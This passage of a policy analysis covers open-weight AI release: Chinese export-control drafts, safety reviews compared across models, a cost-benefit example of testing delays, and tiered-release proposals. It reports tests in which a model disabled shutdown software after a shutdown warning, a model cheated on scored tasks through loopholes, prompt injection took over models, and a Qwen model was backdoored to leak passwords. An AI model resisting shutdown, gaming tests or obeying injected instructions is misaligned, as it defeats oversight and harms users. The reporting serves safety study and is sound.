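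The proposed bans could have more effect, because Akin describes automatic licensing only for restricted technologies. If officials decided that a model's hacking functions fell under a ban, its developer could not rely on an automatic licence to publish them. But the exemption for public technology also covers banned technologies, so a tool already online would be outside the rules, while its unpublished successor might not be. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to release models before the revised catalogue takes effect.

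The ministry's statement also leaves "open source" undefined, so it is unclear whether a model with commercial restrictions, such as Kimi K3, would qualify for an automatic licence.

### What is in force

Public comments on the changes to the catalogue closed on 15 November. China had not yet introduced the new bans, licence requirements or automatic licences by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as proposed.

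One part of Announcement 48 took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, including exports already under way. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the requirement covers licensing a model's weights for use abroad. ChinaTalk found no such interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It thinks a question on the registration form about exports without a contract may refer to open-source releases, where the developer doesn't know who will download the model.

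Registration does not appear to have stopped open releases. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) cites a 22 October post from an account linked to the state broadcaster. The post reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use abroad. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the report did not identify the model versions or the authorisation documents. The report therefore shows that the government wanted companies to know they could continue releasing models openly, but it gives little indication of how officials would treat a more dangerous model.

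The planning ministry announced in early November that it was speeding up work on new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. Like the September effort on open models, these could eventually require more testing than the export rules do.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot hold back

Companies began to limit their models while the catalogue was still a draft. In November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba had announced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, so users could not download and customise the full version. According to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and Tencent released Hy4 in early November. Both developers had reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The companies' recent models were also better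 at defensive work such as finding flaws.

Because it has withheld the weights, Alibaba can still filter requests and ban users, and it could publish the weights later. A model released with weaker hacking skills keeps that limit only until someone trains it further. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built on GLM-5.2's base model, shows how much a skilled team can add through further training. Bloomberg and Infobae do not report whether anyone tested how easily further training could restore the missing skills in Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

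Finding a flaw is also the first step in an attack, so a model that is better at defence may help an attacker choose a target even if it refuses to write the exploit or is unable to. Reducing a model's offensive skill still makes attacks harder for people with little expertise, but it protects much less against a state or a well-funded criminal group.

### Safety, commercial interest and strategy

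Safety is a plausible reason for the cuts in hacking ability. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level at which "it's actually possible to do harm". By then, CrowdStrike had linked a DeepSeek model to attacks in 14 countries, and American AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. The Commerce Ministry cited the misuse of AI against critical infrastructure as a reason for its draft.

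The companies may also have been preparing for the rules. Bloomberg places their changes after the government's proposal, but altering a model takes time, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in the same month as the draft. The companies could still have known what was coming, because the ministry had met developers by July, and the state-linked account reported that officials had consulted the industry since the first half of the year. Removing skills that might soon fall under an export ban would have been prudent even for a company that did not think its model was dangerous.

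Commercial interest explains Alibaba's decision better than it explains Tencent's or Moonshot's. Alibaba has a large cloud business and can earn money when customers use Qwen on its servers. Webster thought this was the most likely reason it had kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed earlier in the year. Alibaba then published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue, but kept its next flagship closed. It seems to be still working out how to make money from its models. Weakening a model's abilities, by contrast, brings no obvious income, although it may make foreign customers and governments less nervous.

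The draft export rules may have given Alibaba another reason to sell API access instead of publishing weights. The Straits Times reports that the company announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the proposed threshold. Publishing their weights would require a licence, even if an automatic one, while selling API access would not. The draft slightly favours API access, which is also better for Alibaba's cloud business, so the company's choice alone doesn't show which reason mattered more.

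Strategic aims explain the draft as a whole better than safety does. The draft also covers chip design, solar technology and translation from minority languages, which have little to do with preventing cyberattacks. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years China has used the catalogue mainly for technologies that other countries depend on, such as those for processing rare earths and battery materials. The ministry says the revision is routine and does not target any country. Charles Li, chief analyst at the security group TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees these AI abilities as strategic assets.

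Automatic licences for open-source releases would be an odd choice if safety were the main aim, because these releases give the developer the least control over misuse. The exception makes more sense if the government wants foreigners to keep building on Chinese models. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0, which received public funding, is based on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's main national model is based on Qwen. Continued open release strengthens China's position as a supplier of base models, while an export catalogue gives Beijing a way to limit access later.

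Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly argues that Beijing is showing it could cut off open models without actually doing so. This power is more limited than control over rare earths, because a country that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it even if China stops publishing new versions. China's influence would come from withholding better models, and it would shrink if developers elsewhere published equally good ones.

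## Which parts of a review survive open release, and how speed is weighed against misuse

European fines and Chinese export licences may change what developers publish next, but they cannot undo a release, so much depends on the review beforehand. The developers in the earlier cases put very different amounts of work into that review.

Thinking Machines, an American start-up, did more than most developers to review its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes that review. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also trained copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested those copies for dangerous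 abilities, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

### The cases compared

| Model | Capability tests | Worst-case test | Outside testing | Staged access | Published evidence | What the developer could still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | In part, on extremist writing | Four partners, before the full model | Four sizes over nine months | Two reports | Larger versions, until November |
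| LLaMA | General benchmarks | None published | By approved researchers who had the weights | Case by case, until the leak | Benchmark results | Later models only |
| Evo 2 | Yes, on excluded viruses | None before release | After release | No | Test results, code and data | Later models only |
| gpt-oss | Yes | Yes | Three reviewers of the method, before release | No | Detailed, without the thresholds | Later models only |
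| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None published by DeepSeek | None published | Commissioned assessment 15 weeks after release | Public preview in April | The outside assessment | Its own API |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking tests | None published | Security partners, before the weights | About two weeks | Hacking scores and counts of flaws | Its own API |
| Kimi K3 | No danger tests at launch | None published | Two governments, on hacking only, before the weights | 11 days on apps and API | The governments' assessment | Its own apps and API |
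| Inkling | Yes | Yes | Four organisations, before release | Early access for testers | A summary without scores | Later models only |

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot kept control of their own services, but no developer in the table could correct a copy that someone else held.

Releases differ most in worst-case testing. Only OpenAI (for gpt-oss) and Thinking Machines reported a full worst-case test, though GPT-2's partners did something close to it in 2019. The practice has not steadily improved over time or kept pace with capability. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are much stronger than gpt-oss but came with less published testing.

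In five of the eight cases (GPT-2, gpt-oss, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling), outsiders tested the model or reviewed the developer's tests before the developer published the weights, or those of the largest version. These outsiders could influence the decision but could not stop a release. DeepSeek's evaluator reported too late to influence the decision.

OpenAI ran a full worst-case test on gpt-oss, and Z.ai limited access to GLM-5.3 to defenders for a period, but nobody did both. A model close to the frontier in hacking needs both, because a test can reveal the danger, but software makers still need time to fix the vulnerabilities the model can exploit.

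### What still works after publication

Outside testing becomes easier once the weights are public, and testers don't need the developer's help. In October 2026, the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through 34 tests. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the group took no money or special access from DeepSeek and used the public API. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. (The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so its ordinary behaviour may differ.)

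A company that runs the model can use this result immediately by adding the instruction, but someone who wants to misuse the model will leave it out. This kind of correction therefore helps far more with accidents than with attacks.

Independent comparisons also help people choose a model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a set of 17 benchmarks that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December. In one, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to process. Within 15 attempts, they took over Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, but closed models did not do better on every benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of the scenarios that offered a loophole for scoring well without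 doing the task.

These results apply to the version the testers used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that safety properties do not automatically carry over to modified models, and proposes that anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes a model evaluate it again. Even a copy with the original name may contain changes. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When triggered, the altered model revealed a project's passwords and keys.

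Microsoft and Nvidia, whose joint guidance the article summarises, therefore want companies to check a file's origin before testing its behaviour. A developer can sign its files cryptographically before release so that users can confirm they received the original. This safeguard continues to work after release for users who check the signature, but it does not stop anyone from deliberately altering the model.

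Zhang describes four layers of protection from the International AI Safety Report: training, controls on deployment, monitoring, and society's ability to withstand harm. After an open release, only the last is fully independent of the person running the model, so defenders need the results of a review as much as the developer does.

### How common careful reviews are

Eight well-known releases are a poor sample, because researchers and journalists write about the cases that stand out. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) looked more widely in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the research institute RAND. They argue that existing evaluations were mostly built for closed models and miss the particular risks of open weights. They propose four proportional evaluation approaches, PE1 to PE4, and compare them with what developers of open-weight models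 were doing.

Their review covered 37 families of models released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none. This is the best evidence that the thorough review of gpt-oss was unusual, although the count gives minor models the same weight as leading ones. It also leaves out GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which came out after the period ended.

SemiAnalysis measured something narrower, finding that only 3.6% of 857 Chinese releases had published safety results. The figure spread through Baptista's Reuters story, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA*, which other outlets reprinted or summarised. The releases date from 2021 to 15 September 2026, and Arab 48 reports that 741 were models for products and 116 were for research.

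SemiAnalysis searched each release's model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a specific finding about a named model, such as its resistance to jailbreaks or its dangerous capabilities. It did not count general claims that the developer had made the model safe. Thirty-one releases qualified, but only nine (1.1% of all releases searched) had such a finding by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

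Several features of the method limit what the figure means:

- SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes. A company that tests its largest model and publishes ten smaller versions can therefore score one out of 11.
- The sample includes closed models, so 3.6% is not a rate for open release.
- The firm gave no equivalent figure for American companies and warned against using its percentages to rank companies by safety.
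- A missing result does not prove a missing test.

CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and found serious risks in some Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported, so people deciding whether to download one of these models usually could not find out how it had performed.

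Weak safety practice extends beyond China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came last. The index grades companies as a whole, so it is limited evidence about any single release.

### A worked example

A developer deciding whether to test for longer has to compare the losses from delay with the harm that the extra testing might prevent. The following numbers are invented, and a "unit" stands for any common measure of loss.

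Suppose a developer can delay a release for two months at a cost of 20 units in lost sales, lost attention and benefits that users get later. There is a 2% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, and two months of testing would catch 70% of such flaws. If the developer finds one, it repairs the model or withholds it. The harm that waiting can be expected to prevent is

chance of a flaw × share of flaws caught × harm from a flaw.

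With open weights, a flaw would cause a loss of 2,000 units because nobody could withdraw the model. Two more months of testing would reduce the expected loss by 0.02 × 0.7 × 2,000 = 28 units, more than the 20 units lost by waiting. Behind an API, the developer could switch the model off or correct it, so the same flaw might cause a loss of only 100 units. With the same chance of a flaw, the extra testing would then save 1.4 units, which would not justify the delay.

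Suppose a rival is about to publish a similar open-weight model, and half the harm would happen through that model whatever the first developer did. Waiting would then save only 14 units, so the developer releases. But the rival can make the same calculation about the first developer, and then neither tests for longer.

If both wait, neither falls behind the other, and each loses only 5 units from the delay. Together they lose 10 units and save the full 28.

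| Situation | Cost of waiting | Harm avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, no rival | 20 | 28 | Wait |
| API that the developer can correct | 20 | 1.4 | Release |
| Open weights, half the harm comes through a rival anyway | 20 | 14 | Release |
| Open weights, both developers wait | 5 each | 28 | Wait |

The example treats harm to strangers as the developer's own loss, which overstates how much real developers stand to lose. The developer bears most of the losses from delay, while the victims of a cyberattack bear the harm from the flaw. A company that expected to bear a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits or a ruined reputation, would count a saving of 2.8 units instead of 28 and release even without a rival. Fines such as the EU's matter partly because they narrow the gap between the developer's losses and the total damage.

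Competition seems to have made developers and governments bolder about open release. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* quotes Stanford researchers who think DeepSeek's success probably played a pivotal role in "expanding the willingness to accept the risks" of open weights. They point to the US government's support for open models in July 2025 and OpenAI's release of gpt-oss the following month. The timing fits their explanation but does not prove it. OpenAI also delayed gpt-oss for more tests despite the competition.

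Two companies that wanted to wait together would need to trust each other, and in the United States they might also worry about competition law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety and on preventing theft. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

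The evaluation is the part of this plan that is valuable for safety. The schedule could undermine it, because an evaluator who found a problem late would delay a release the developer had promised. An American exemption also would not bind developers in Beijing or Hangzhou, and the proposal's main purpose is to win customers back from them.

### Marginal risk and small increases

The third row of the table is a marginal-risk calculation. This is the right way to work out what one release changes, provided the developer is realistic about the share of harm that would happen anyway.

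Developers can easily overestimate that share, because a rival's model is a substitute only for people who can run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 Mozilla report in which the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it.

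If the rival would publish six months later, an early release gives attackers six months before defenders have prepared. Until the rival publishes, it may also change its mind. Treating its release as certain makes that release more likely, since the rival may be looking for the same excuse to publish.

Thinking Machines accepts part of this criticism. It says that finding a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is important but insufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use because it can handle images and sound or is easy to adapt. But it still framed its conclusion as a comparison, saying that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models.

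Many such conclusions can add up to a large increase in risk. Suppose each new model raises the total risk by 5%, and every developer considers that acceptable. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.05^*n* times what it was at the start, so it has more than doubled after 15 releases.

One remedy is to compare each model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rivals. If an industry decided that risk should never exceed one and a half times its starting level, the ninth release in this example would cross the limit. But the ninth developer could fairly object that it added no more risk than each of the other eight did, that their models would still be available, and that withholding its own would reduce the risk by less than 5%. A limit on total risk therefore works only if developers or governments agree on it early and somebody tracks the total. Better defences can also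 lower the total, which would allow further releases.

Open models' small advances are easier to track because similar abilities appear first in closed models. In 2024 the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, described the abilities of closed models as good indicators of what open models might do later. A gap of some months between the two lets reviewers look at the strongest closed model and ask whether society is ready for everybody to have its abilities, before open models gradually reach them.

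### When nobody knows the probabilities

An obvious objection to the worked example is that nobody knows whether the chance of a dangerous flaw is 2%, 0.2% or 20%. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) found industry-wide confusion in June about how to measure AI risk. Even extensive testing may not settle the question. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and it expected such assurances to become harder to give.

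The objection is correct about the number but doesn't make the calculation useless. A developer can turn it round and ask how likely a flaw would have to be for waiting to pay:

- about 1.4% with open weights and no rival
- about 2.9% with open weights if half the harm comes through a rival anyway
- about 29% behind the API

People who cannot agree on a probability may still agree that it is below 29%, or that they cannot rule out 1.4%. The wide gap between open weights and the API also remains when the other numbers change a lot. The decision in the rival's case is more fragile, because raising the chance of a flaw from 2% to 3% reverses it.

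The share of flaws that testing catches is just as uncertain, but developers have more control over it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, 2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both support worst-case tests for open-weight models. If a developer skips such a test and catches 30% of flaws instead of 70%, waiting two months saves only 12 units, which is too little to justify the delay. That would be a bad reason to release quickly when the developer could run a better test.

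The loss from delay is also uncertain. If it falls to 5 units because customers can use the model through an API during the tests, waiting is the better choice even when half the harm would come through a rival. Two months may still be too short to answer some questions. NTIA cites a view that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

The method does not work for rare catastrophes. If a flaw in a biology model could cause 200,000 units of harm, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a flaw exceeds about 1 in 7,000. No test can distinguish 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 10,000, so two careful people could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. A red line is more useful here because it depends on something testers can observe, such as whether a novice can use the model to complete a step that normally requires an expert. Deciding where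 to draw the line still takes judgement, but the developer can decide before it has a finished model and a launch date.

### Two proposals for tiered release

Staged release reduces the downside of waiting because some people can use the model while others test it. Two proposals turn this into a general system. One is *Beyond the Binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and the other is from Thinking Machines.

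| Question | Centre for Future Generations | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Government AI safety institutes, with experts in fields such as biology | The developer, which promises to publish its criteria |
| What lies between closed and open? | Downloads for verified researchers, and sandboxes where they can use a model without getting its weights | A limited API, a monitored public API, hosted fine-tuning, and access to the model's internals for vetted safety researchers |
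| When does access widen? | When the developer has shown that the model meets a safety standard | When evidence about the model and society's defences supports it |
| Can a model stay closed? | Yes, perhaps for good | Yes, although later evidence may change the decision |

The think tank wants a common standard because one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. It suggests building on the UK AI Security Institute's safety cases, in which a developer makes precise claims about a system's safety and supports each with evidence and argument. It would keep open access for most models and reserve the restricted channels for frontier models that cross a danger threshold but have clear scientific value.

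The weakest step in the think tank's proposal is letting credentialed researchers download the weights. The think tank compares this with medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which check users' identities and security. But LLaMA's weights leaked even though Meta had vetted its applicants. Sandboxes avoid this problem because researchers can study the model without downloading the weights.

Thinking Machines has a more practical answer to the same need, which is hosted fine-tuning. Customers train a model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can revoke access. The company sells such a service, called Tinker, so it would profit if other developers copied the idea. Even so, a hosted service lets defenders build their own tools before criminals can get the model, though it also lets customers do more harm than a plain API would.

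The company admits that it has not worked out what evidence should move a model to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should stop a release, or how to measure whether society is ready. Until it answers these questions, which are most of the hard ones, it decides case by case and can always conclude that the evidence supports the next step. The Centre for Future Generations wants outside standards to govern that decision, but the safety institutes have not yet written them, and the Centre acknowledges that the institutes have quite different priorities.

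Both systems cost money because somebody has to check applications, run secure servers and monitor use. *Beyond the Binary* says developers who believe in openness should be ready to pay. Large companies can afford this, but a university group often can't and might stop publishing strong models altogether. Testing is expensive too, particularly when testers have to modify the model. Casper and colleagues point out that computing costs make such tests hard to carry out across thousands of models.

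It makes sense to require little review for most models. RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* notes that EU law already requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate to their aims, so that evaluations produce useful information without an excessive burden. In the worked example, a 0.1% chance of a dangerous flaw would not justify a two-month delay, even for a model with open weights, because waiting would save only 1.4 units.

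Research would also be harder without open weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that scientists need the weights mainly to fine-tune models and to examine how they work inside. Ordinary APIs serve both purposes badly. Hosted fine-tuning would meet much of the first need. Vetted access to a model's internals would meet the second for those who got it, but an unknown student with a good idea would probably wait longer than a professor at a famous university.

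The more serious objection is that tiered release lets a few companies and governments decide who may use advanced AI. Thinking Machines itself warns that without strong open models, expertise could end up in a handful of laboratories. When the United States banned foreign access to Claude Fable 5, Americans also lost access without warning because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026).

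The Centre for Future Generations accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. It says withholding them may be the safest course if governments, safety institutes and experts broadly agree. People in countries with no say in that agreement could reasonably disagree. Published rules, a right of appeal and regular reviews of withheld models would limit the power of whoever runs the tiers, and so would helping people use the open models that already exist.

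Concentration of power is a strong argument against keeping a model from the public indefinitely on its developer's word, but a weak one against a two-month test, because everyone gets the same files at the end if the model passes.
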